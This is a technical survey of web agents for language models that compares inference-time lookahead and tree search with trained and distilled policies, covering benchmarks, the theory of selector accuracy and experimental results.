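# Lookahead at inference time versus trained policies in language-model web agents

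## How a web agent chooses its next action

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites by operating a browser. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a flight or delete a review, and it clicks, types and scrolls until the task seems done. In current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. The surrounding software gives the model the page, the model outputs an action, and the software performs it in the browser.

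One bad click can spoil a long task, so much research focuses on improving each choice, in two broad ways. The agent can look ahead, comparing several possible actions by what each would lead to before choosing one. Or developers can train the model beforehand so that the first action it proposes is more often right.

### One shopping task, step by step

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the WebDreamer agent, includes a task in which the agent must go to a shop's "Data Storage" category and buy the least expensive 512 GB disk. The agent starts on the shop's home page. The software records the page's contents, and the model reads this record together with the task and proposes an action, such as clicking "Electronics". The browser executes the click, the site returns a page listing the sub-categories of Electronics,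 and the loop repeats. In a good run, the agent might go on through "Computers & Accessories" to "Data Storage", compare the prices there, open one product, add it to the cart, place the order and stop.

A web agent chooses from a short list of actions. In *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues let agents click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go to a URL, and go back or forward. Each element on the page has a number, which the agent uses to choose where to click. For example, "click [1582]" presses the "Add to Cart" button if that button is number 1582.

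The model can receive the page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline that gives each element's role (such as link, button, or text box) and wording. The outline keeps most of the page's structure and is much shorter than the HTML. The agent's *policy* is the model that reads the task and the page and proposes the next action.

### The formal decision problem

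Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions made with incomplete information. Five of its parts matter here.

The *state* $s_t$ is everything that determines how the site will behave next. For the disk task, it includes the page on the screen, the contents of the cart, the shop's stock and the database of past orders. The *observation* $o_t$ is the part of the state that the agent receives at step $t$, and the *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does. The *transition function* $T$ turns a state and an action into the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$; on a website, the site's software computes it. The *reward* is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if it has not.

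*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) includes a task to buy the least expensive red blanket in a category. To check whether an agent has succeeded, a program opens the most recent order in the shop and looks for the right product code and the word "Red". An agent that finds the right blanket but stops at the cart therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as an agent that never left the home page. The share of tasks with a reward of 1 is the *success rate*, which nearly all experiments on web agents report.

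The agent sees only part of the state because a browser shows only part of it. WebArena's observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the tab in focus, and experimenters can cut that content down further to whatever fits on the screen. The prices on the second page of a product list are missing from it, and so is the stock database. As *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the agent has to infer the rest from what it has already seen and done. Hence the policy normally takes in the history as well as the current page:

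$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid g,\, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here $g$ is the task, $\pi$ the policy and $\theta$ its weights, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples an action at random, with some actions more probable than others. Long histories of pages can confuse a model, so agents often trim them. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) kept the full record of the model's earlier thoughts and actions in its input, but only the three latest page observations.

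Papers differ on whether $T$ is deterministic. Zhou and colleagues define it so that the same action in the same state always gives the same result. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) treats web tasks as inherently random because pages can change unpredictably while the agent works. Each description suits its own setting. A private copy of a shop with frozen data will list the same disks every time, but a real shop may sell out of the cheapest one between two clicks.

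### The same step taken three ways

Go back to the shop's home page, with the disk still to buy.

A *reactive agent* asks its policy for one action and executes it without comparing alternatives. If the policy proposes "Office Products", the agent clicks it. The agent is still reactive if the policy reasons at length first. Many agents write out a chain of thought before each action, a format called ReAct, and *AMBER* (2026) describes this as the usual way to build a modern agent.

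An agent with *lookahead* gets several candidate actions from the policy instead. In the disk example, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into the search box. A second model, the *world model*, then predicts the page (or the change to the page) that each action would produce. It predicts that clicking "Electronics" would show three sub-categories, including "Computers & Accessories", and that clicking "Office Products" would show office electronics, school supplies and furniture. A third model, the *scorer*, rates each prediction by how far it advances the task. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it. One language model with three prompts can fill all three roles.

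As a formula, with $C_t$ for the set of candidates, $M$ for the world model and $V$ for the scorer, the basic lookahead rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in C_t} V\big(g,\, M(o_t, a)\big)$$

An agent that uses lookahead chooses the candidate action whose predicted next state scores highest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "propose–simulate–score" in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the world models that make such predictions. Researchers also call the scorer a value function or a reward model.

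The number of candidates is the *width* of the lookahead, and the number of steps followed for each is its *depth*. The formula has depth 1, while the disk example has depth 2. After predicting the Electronics page, the system simulates a click on "Computers & Accessories" and predicts the next page, which contains "Data Storage". A sequence of actions and resulting states, real or simulated, is a *rollout*. At depths above 1, the scorer rates the rollout instead of a single predicted page. The agent still executes only the first action. It then looks at the actual page and plans again, so it can choose a different second action if its prediction about step two was wrong.

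The scorer in this example gives one of three verdicts, complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several verdicts. The average can exceed 0.5 only if some verdicts are "complete". A score of 0.8 is therefore generous for a rollout that has only reached a category page, and the number is best read as an illustration.

For the search box, the world model predicts a list of products with a title, a price and a cart button for each, but it does not predict the actual products or prices. It has little basis for predicting the prices because, although it stands in for $T$, it starts from the observation rather than the full state, and the observation does not include them. Simulation of this kind can indicate which click leads towards the disks, but the agent has to open the list to find out which disk is cheapest.

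Two variants of this rule don't use predictions. *Reranking* scores each candidate action, such as "click Electronics", using only the action and the current page. *Real-execution search* uses the site itself instead of a world model. The agent clicks "Electronics", looks at the resulting page, returns to the home page and tries the next candidate. This shows exactly what each category page contains, but going back in the browser does not undo actions such as placing an order.

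A *trained policy* takes the step in the same way as a reactive agent, with one proposal that the agent executes. The difference lies in what happened earlier. In imitation learning, developers collect recorded runs in which a person or a stronger agent succeeded, and adjust the weights so that the recorded action becomes more probable on each recorded page. In reinforcement learning the agent attempts whole tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. The usual objective, which *AMBER* also adopts, is the average total reward of an attempt:

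$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots + \gamma^n R_n\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over rollouts under the current policy, $R_0$ to $R_n$ are the rewards at each step, and $n$ is the last step. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a final 1 for success or 0 for failure and $\gamma$ equals 1, the sum equals that final reward. $J$ is then the probability of completing the task, so training directly optimizes the success rate.

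An untrained agent may almost never earn the reward of 1. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can stall learning. Web tasks need a well-coordinated series of actions, so most attempts earn nothing, and a failed attempt gives little indication of which action was wrong.

### Changing the weights or computing at every step

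Training changes the weights once, which may take many thousands of attempts, but afterwards each step of the disk task needs the same computation as before. Lookahead can leave the weights unchanged, but it uses extra computation at inference time (while the agent is working) on every step of every task. In the disk example, each candidate needs two page predictions, one imagined follow-up click and one score, so three candidates require twelve model calls, in addition to proposing the candidates. A reactive agent makes only one call. Averaging over several rollouts multiplies the number of lookahead calls again.

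When a lookahead system is described as needing "no training", that often applies only to the policy. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports a system in which the world model was trained but the policy that acts was not. The training data came from 2,839 recorded runs. The researchers merged runs that had passed through the same page and taken different actions there, which gave 7,730 decision points with more than one known outcome. The world model had to describe the result of one action. A second language model, acting as a judge, saw only that description and two real pages, and had to pick the page that the action had produced. The world model earned a reward when the judge picked correctly. Developers also train scorers to rank actions, including two that the paper cites, Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter. An experiment that compares lookahead with a trained policy may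 therefore be comparing two uses of training data.

Developers can combine lookahead with a trained policy. In the simplest combination, the policy generates candidate actions and lookahead chooses among them. A world model can also be used to train the policy before the agent is deployed. In *DynaWeb* (2026), the policy practises on simulated pages, and reinforcement learning updates its weights based on the results. Li and colleagues describe a further variant, Dyna-Think, in which training teaches the policy to predict the results of candidate actions within its own chain of thought and then choose the best one. This variant is both a trained policy and a form of inference-time lookahead, since the weights change once and the agent also uses extra computation at every step.

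### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for checking success. For lookahead, what matters most about a benchmark is whether the experimenter can restore the site to its earlier state. On a sandbox, a copy of a site that researchers run themselves, an agent can try placing an order and the experimenter can then erase it. The experimenter can't reset a live site this way because someone else runs it.

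| Benchmark | Setting | Tasks | Sites | Check of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Sandbox, can be reset | 128 small environments | Synthetic pages | Reward at the end of the attempt |
| WebArena | Sandbox, can be reset | 812 | 6 applications | Match with a known answer, or inspection of the site's data |
| WebArena-Lite | Sandbox, can be reset | 165 | WebArena's, one per task | Checking functions for each task |
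| VisualWebArena | Sandbox, can be reset | 910 | 3 | As in WebArena, plus checks on images |
| WebVoyager | Live | 643 | 15 | Human judges or a language model |
| Mind2Web-Live | Live | 542, of which 104 for testing | 69 in the test set | Required intermediate steps |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | 300 | 136 | Human judges or a language model |

Liu, Guu and colleagues built MiniWoB++, a set of tiny artificial pages with tasks such as ticking named checkboxes or forwarding an email. According to Farama's current documentation, *Basic Usage*, 25 of its environments can behave differently from run to run even after an identical reset.

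WebArena has working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, plus a map and an encyclopedia. *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a smaller version that drops the tasks spanning several sites and repairs some tasks that had implausible conditions. VisualWebArena reuses the shop and the forum, adds a site for classified advertisements, and sets tasks that require looking at pictures. In all three, the sites can be reset but do not reset themselves between tasks, as Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out for WebArena and VisualWebArena in *WebArena-Pro*. An order placed in one task stays in the database during the next and can distort its result.

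WebVoyager tests agents on live sites such as Amazon and Booking, which have pop-ups and change constantly. Its tasks are fairly easy. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a crude agent that only typed a query into Google and opened a result, and it solved 51 percent of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The same agent solved 22 percent of a sample from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web.

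Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live are both based on Mind2Web, an older collection of saved pages on which an agent could only follow the recorded path. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, which moved a selection of these tasks back to the real sites. It counts a task as done when the agent has passed every "key node", a step that any route to the goal must include. About a year after Mind2Web's release, 96 of the 780 tasks that Pan, Kong and colleagues examined no longer worked at all. Xue and colleagues later checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated solutions. They promise to replace tasks in Online-Mind2Web as these expire. This keeps the benchmark usable, but two success rates measured a year apart may come from somewhat different tests.

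## Theory: what has to be true for lookahead to improve a policy

Lookahead compares candidate actions and takes the winner instead of the policy's first choice. This helps only if the winner is right more often than the first choice, and we can work out when that happens using basic probability.

### A condition on a single step

An action is right if it is a correct next step towards completing the task. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's first choice is right, and let $c$ be the probability that at least one of $k$ candidates is right, which researchers call coverage. The selector chooses one of the candidates. In simulated lookahead it consists of the world model and the scorer, and in reranking it is the scorer alone. Let $q$ be the probability that the selector picks a right candidate when there is one.

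The agent takes a right action only if the list contains one and the selector picks it, which happens with probability $cq$. Lookahead therefore improves the step only if

$$cq > p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > \frac{p}{c}$$

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) uses the same product for systems that generate several answers and return one. The product holds by definition, so the answers don't have to be independent.

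If the policy's first choice is always on the list, a selector that always returned it would be right with probability $p$ overall, so its $q$ would be exactly the threshold $p/c$. A selector therefore improves on the policy only if it beats the policy's own ranking on the steps where the list contains a right action.

For a policy with $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, lookahead helps only if the selector's $q is above 0.625$. The table shows the effect on a task of five steps that must all be right, assuming the steps are independent.

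| First choice right ($p$) | Coverage ($c$) | Selector ($q$) | Each step right | All five steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | No lookahead | 0.50 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | – | No lookahead | 0.90 | 59.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 25.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 66.4% |

The selector with $q = 0.8$ more than triples the success of the weak policy but cuts that of the strong one by more than half. For the strong policy, with $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$, the threshold for $q$ is 0.947. A better policy needs a better selector and has less to gain from it. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that a method that only selects cannot exceed its coverage. Even a perfect selector could therefore add only 5 points per step to the strong policy, compared with 30 for the weak one.

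Generating more candidates can raise coverage, but the computation may be better used on the selector. Emadi gives an invented example in which each candidate is right with probability 0.2 and uses one of 12 available units of computation. A selector with $q = 0.65$ uses little computation and leaves enough for ten candidates. Coverage is then 89 percent, and the system returns a right answer 58 percent of the time. A selector with $q = 0.95$ uses more and leaves enough for only six candidates, so coverage falls to 74 percent, but the system is right 70 percent of the time.

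Extra candidates also add less than independent draws would, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27 percent on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96 percent coverage, but the measured solve rates give 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. With many more tries, coverage reaches 98 percent, yet choosing the most common answer stays near 43 percent correct, which implies a $q$ of about 0.44. A web agent that misunderstands a page will probably have the same problem, because the misunderstanding will affect all its candidates.

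### From one step to a whole task

The five-step figures assume that every step is equally hard, that mistakes on different steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Real web tasks violate all three assumptions to some degree.

First, tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy is always right on half the tasks and always wrong on the other half. Its average $p$ is still 0.5, but it completes 50 percent of five-step tasks, not the 3.1 percent it would complete if $p$ were 0.5 on every task. Lookahead can hurt only on the first half and help only on the second. Multiplying a benchmark's average $c$ by its average $q$ can therefore mislead. As Emadi notes, the correct figure is the average of $cq$ over the tasks, which is generally different.

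Many mistakes on the web are also recoverable. Suppose a wrong click only wastes one step, and the agent has ten steps to make the five right ones. With $p = 0.5$, it succeeds 62 percent of the time without lookahead. With lookahead and $c = 0.8$, it succeeds 89 percent of the time at $q = 0.8$ and 57 percent at $q = 0.6$. The threshold for $q$ is still 0.625, because a higher chance of a right step always raises success. But the selector with $q = 0.8$ now multiplies the success rate by about 1.4 instead of 3.4, and with a high enough step limit it would do little except save time.

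The threshold changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. Opening the wrong category is easy to undo, but an order for the wrong disk may be final. A selector that reliably prevents wrong orders could be worth using even if it picked slightly worse links than the policy and its $cq$ fell just below $p$.

Accuracy on separate steps can also miss effects that show up only over a whole task. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, studied this in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which planning software can work out the best action. They collected 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions that included the planner's, so coverage was complete and the share of correct choices measures $q$ directly. The model Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly 85.3 percent of the time when it scored the bare actions, 85.2 percent when it first simulated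 each outcome, and 93.8 percent when it saw the true outcomes.

Over 134 complete games, the model's own simulations raised success from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, and the agent revisited places less often, even though the simulations were useless judged by these decisions alone. This may be because the separate decisions came from the planner's runs, with some random detours mixed in, while an agent playing by itself gets into different situations and proposes different candidates. The inequality is still correct, but $p$, $c$ and $q$ have to be measured in the situations the agent meets.

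### Prediction errors grow with depth

The value of $q$ depends partly on the world model. After the first step, the model predicts each page from its previous prediction instead of a real page, so an early error carries over. If each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right and the model never recovers from an error, a two-step rollout is right 81 percent of the time and a five-step rollout 59 percent.

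The standard result on this in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma. It bounds how far a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in reality. Let $e$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at any step, and suppose that it predicts rewards correctly and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. With discount factor $\gamma$, the lemma gives

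$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's real value and $\hat V$ its value in the model. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so the possible error grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason why some researchers keep simulated rollouts short, for instance below ten steps.

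Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original bound is far too pessimistic when errors are large or horizons long. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share $e$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the probability on which the model and reality still agree. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-e)^t$ of it remains. Their bound, which they prove cannot be improved, is

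$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the largest possible value is 10. The original bound allows an error of 9.0, and the new one allows 4.7.

The same argument is simpler for a web task whose only reward is a final 1 or 0. After $d$ simulated steps, the model's estimate of the chance of success can be wrong by at most $1-(1-e)^d$. With $e = 0.1$, this bound is 10 percentage points at depth 1, 19 at depth 2 and 41 at depth 5. The plan that looks best in the model can fall short of the actual best plan by up to twice this error, because the model may overestimate the first and underestimate the second. An agent that replans after every real step at least starts each simulation from a real page.

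These are worst cases, and an error matters only if it changes which candidate the agent chooses. A world model can invent every product title on a page and still predict correctly which link leads to the disks, or reproduce most of the page but miss the button needed for the next click. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accumulated error may get too much of the blame for bad simulations. The one-step error is more likely the problem, it argues, because developers commonly train models to reduce a different error from the one that the theory requires to be small.

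Some measurements fit this view. In *PatchWorld* (2026), a language model predicted what an agent would observe next in seven environments. The word overlap between prediction and reality averaged 0.64 after one step and 0.59 after five, the length of the longest rollouts, so most of the shortfall was already present after one step. Overlap may overstate accuracy, though, because much of an observation's wording may stay the same whatever the agent does. *WebEvolver*, which trains a web agent together with a world model, also measured a decline with depth.

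Bounds of this kind sometimes appear in papers on language-model agents, and it is easy to read too much into them. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, a paper presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, describe an agent that writes down short facts after each attempt, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. It then uses them when it proposes actions, simulates outcomes and estimates values. The paper proves one theorem, about an idealized agent that stores the state of the world as a set of facts. The agent's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

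$$\frac{2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_{\text{plan}}$$

$\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ measures what the agent loses by treating different situations as the same when their facts match. Despite its name, it does not measure the simulator's error. $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning. The theorem assumes a perfect world model, so it proves nothing about simulation error. For an imperfect model, the authors add a term proportional to $\delta_{\text{model}}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta_{\text{model}}$ is the one-step error. They take this term from earlier results similar to the simulation lemma and leave its constants unspecified. They don't estimate any of these quantities for their agent, and they describe the bounds as motivation for the design, not guarantees.

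Holt and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the theorem. On a small frozen-lake game, an agent that reasoned and acted without lookahead had a total return of −265. Adding the facts raised it to 20, and then adding lookahead raised it to 32, though the error margins were wide and overlapped. On three household tasks, lookahead roughly doubled the average return, from about 10 with facts alone to about 21. They report that lookahead without the facts could make the agent worse.

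### The highest score is usually too high

The scorer makes errors too, and choosing the highest score favours the candidates on which it errs upwards. Suppose several candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The winner is then the candidate with the luckiest error, so its score is too high on average even if the scorer has no general bias. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as an inequality for any set of random scores $X_a$:

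$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the effect for normally distributed errors. The effect grows with both the spread of the errors and the number of candidates. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring of four equally good candidates is overrated by about 0.10, and the highest-scoring of ten by about 0.15.

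This does no harm when the candidates are equally good, but it does when one is right and scoring errors can put another ahead of it. Suppose the right action's true score is 0.1 higher than each of the others' and the errors again have a standard deviation of 0.1. The selector picks the right action 76 percent of the time from two candidates, 55 percent from four, and 34 percent from ten. Adding candidates therefore both raises $c$ and lowers $q$.

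Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a related result for systems that sample $N$ responses and return the highest-scoring one. If the scorer is imperfect, performance can get worse once $N$ passes a critical value. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell, while the winning scores kept rising. They also designed a more cautious selection rule that provably avoids this decline even with many candidates, so the decline comes from always choosing the top-scoring response.

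A world model's errors can also make an action look better than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that a link leads to the checkout, even an accurate scorer will prefer that link. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation and notes that it can get worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

Averaging several scores removes some of the noise. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model judged which of two robot videos showed the better attempt, and its accuracy rose from 81.5 percent with one evaluation to 87.4 percent with eight. But averaging can't remove an error that every evaluation shares. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

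Research on board games shows that deeper search can also make decisions worse. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), the effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and when the scorer can give only a few distinct scores. Web pages often have many links, and the scorer in the disk example gives only three verdicts, so deeper search may hurt web agents too. However, the effect is uncommon in real games such as chess.

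### How accurate the selector has to be in practice

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that varied the selector's accuracy directly. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from the harder Bird benchmark, and short Python programs for 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A second model, the discriminator, judged whether each program was correct.

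They compared three ways of using its judgements. Reranking scored five complete programs and returned the best. Iterative correction repeatedly revised a program based on its score. Tree search built the program piece by piece and scored each piece by completing the program in several ways and judging the results.

To control accuracy, the researchers first built an artificial discriminator that had access to the correct results. It returned the true score with a set probability and the reverse of that score otherwise. On the database tasks, this probability had to reach about 80 percent before any of the methods beat the program that CodeLlama generated without selection. Tree search did worse than the other two methods at 80 percent or below and better at 90 percent. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

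The actual language models of the time mostly fell short. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo chose the correct one about 76 percent of the time on the database tasks and 94 percent on the mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose correctly 67 percent of the time on Spider. Its accuracy rose to 90 percent when its input also included whether each program ran and what it returned.

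The quantities $p$, $c$ and $q$ can describe the study's reranking results if they apply to whole programs instead of single steps. The success rate without selection is $p$, and the success rate with the artificial discriminator at full accuracy closely approximates $c$. Dividing the success rates gives the following values.

| Benchmark | $p$ | $c$ | Threshold for $q$ | $q$ of GPT-3.5-Turbo | $q$ when it also saw execution results |
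|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Bird | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

On Spider, where CodeLlama's first program was already fairly good, the same discriminator that helped elsewhere lowered success from 62.3 to 58.3 percent. When the discriminator was given execution results, success rose to 67.0 percent. This is encouraging for real-execution search, because its scorer also receives the results of execution.

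The 90 percent figure is a poor guide to current web agents because it comes from outdated models, from programs instead of web pages, and from a comparison between tree search and reranking. The table shows that the accuracy needed to beat the unaided policy varies widely by task. Pairwise accuracy is also an easier test than $q$. A discriminator that picks the right candidate in 90 percent of pairwise comparisons would rank it above all three wrong candidates only 73 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent.

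Later work supports the general point that selection is often the bottleneck. Iyengar examined seven benchmarks, including software-engineering agents, and found that every fixed rule for dividing computation between generating candidates and checking them did badly in some setting. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that search works best where a system can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and programming. A deployed web agent usually has no such check. The program that inspects the shop's database is part of the benchmark, and a real user's agent can't call it.

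### Training the policy to imitate search

Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability of completing the task if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its old policy $\pi$ afterwards. By the policy improvement theorem, an agent that always takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi$ does at least as well as the old policy from every state. This guarantee requires exact values, which a language model's simulations do not provide. If lookahead still chooses better actions, developers can train the policy to make the same choices without it.

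With an imperfect model, the benefit of lookahead depends on whether the model ranks policies in the right order. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares a policy improved by one round of planning with one fully optimized in the same model. If the model ranks these two in the wrong order, the fully optimized policy does no better in reality than the one-round policy, and may do worse.

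Training a policy on the choices of a search procedure is called distillation. The search procedure runs on many practice situations, and the developers record what it chose in each. *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the usual training objective, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid h, g)\big]$$

Here $a^\star$ is the action that search chose, $h$ is the history of observations and $g$ is the goal. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}$ makes the chosen actions more probable, so the policy can later propose them straight away. Agent Q is a web agent trained on the results of search in roughly this way.

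In the earlier example, search was right with probability 0.64 per step and the policy with probability 0.5. Perfect imitation of search would raise the policy's $p$ to 0.64 and remove the extra calls. Running the same search on top of the new policy would then gain nothing unless $c$ or $q$ had also improved, though $c$ might well improve because a better policy tends to propose better candidates. During training, developers can also discard failed runs using the benchmark's success check, which the agent doesn't have at inference time, so the policy need not copy all of the selector's mistakes.

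A policy can also learn to do some of the search internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that an agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle, with no search procedure built in, learned to plan and made better plans when given extra steps to think. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains language-model agents to produce a short forecast before acting, much as Dyna-Think does.

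Distillation works best in situations the agent meets repeatedly. An agent that handles returns in the same shop every day sees the same few pages, and once it has learned the right click on each, search adds little. How well the agent handles new situations depends largely on how varied its training data is. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018) warns that a policy distilled from plans may generalize badly if its training settings were too similar. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on performance in new settings that improves when developers distil on more diverse states.

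A policy can still transfer well to settings it wasn't trained in. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026), a policy distilled from a planner was trained in buildings with three to six rooms and also worked well in buildings with 18. But the larger buildings followed the same rules as the smaller ones, whereas a new website may have different menus, forms and checkout steps.

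On an unfamiliar site, $p$ is likely to fall, which lowers the threshold for lookahead to help. But $c$ and $q$ may fall as well, because the site is just as new to the world model and the scorer. Simulation helps there only if the models' general knowledge of websites predicts what a link does better than it predicts which link to click. Real-execution search has a more reliable advantage because it opens the pages and observes the results. Distillation cannot fully reproduce that advantage. If search finds the cheapest disk by opening three product pages, a policy that sees only the category page cannot determine today's prices, however much it is trained.

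## Search experiments in which the agent visits pages and goes back

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that real-execution search, which tries actions on the site itself, raises success rates on realistic web tasks. Researchers usually compare later systems with the one it describes.

### Best-first search, step by step

Their method is a best-first search. It always continues from the most promising page found so far, even if that page lies on a different branch from the one it has just visited. One round works as follows:

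1. The policy generates 20 responses to the current page. The software counts how often each action occurs and keeps the five most common.
2. These five candidates join a queue. Each takes the score of the page it starts from, because scoring every new page at once would mean many more trips back and forth.
3. The software takes the highest-scoring entry from the queue, goes to the page it leads to, and has the scorer rate that page.
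4. The policy proposes five actions on the new page, and these join the queue too, unless the page is already five steps deep.
5. The search stops when a score passes a set threshold or when it has used up its budget of 20 pages. The agent then goes to the best page found and continues from there.

The search has a width of 5, a depth of 5 and a budget of 20. GPT-4o receives the task and the screenshots so far and gives one of the three verdicts from the disk example. The software averages 20 verdicts. This search can commit to a whole sequence of actions because the agent has already seen where it ends, whereas simulated lookahead commits to one action at a time.

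Going back is difficult because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed. The software instead resets the environment and replays every action that led to the earlier page, so returning to a page four clicks deep takes a reset and four clicks.

In one shopping task, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, GPT-4o added the first item, went back to the home page and got lost. With search, it added the first item, explored several dead ends and backtracked, then typed a search query and found the second item.

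On VisualWebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9 to 26.4 percent, a relative gain of 39.7 percent and a record at the time. On WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. Extra steps alone did not have this effect. A reactive GPT-4o agent allowed 30 actions per task reached 19.8 percent on VisualWebArena, while the search agent could commit to only five actions. Llama-3-70B, a weaker model, gained even more on VisualWebArena, from 7.6 to 16.7 percent, but GPT-4o was still the scorer, so some of that gain came from a stronger model's judgement. Later agents score far higher, and these results now matter mainly for the size of the gains.

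### Budget, width, depth and scorer

Koh and colleagues tested different search settings on 200 VisualWebArena tasks. The reactive agent solved 24.5 percent of them. Searching up to five pages raised this to 32.0 percent, and searching up to 20 raised it to 37.0 percent. They also tried running the whole task several times and using the scorer to pick the best attempt, but the success rate levelled off at about 30 percent after seven runs.

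*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of width and depth on WebArena with its own search agent. The two sets of success rates follow almost the same pattern.

| Depth | Width | 200 VisualWebArena tasks | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 24.5% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% | 33.7% |
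| 3 | 5 | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% | 35.8% |

At depth 1, going from three candidates to five adds about 6 points in both studies. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 adds only about 2 points, but this is a weak test of the value of looking further ahead. Koh and colleagues allowed 20 pages per search, and a full tree of width 5 and depth 2 has 30, so their deeper searches had hardly any budget left for pages beyond depth 2.

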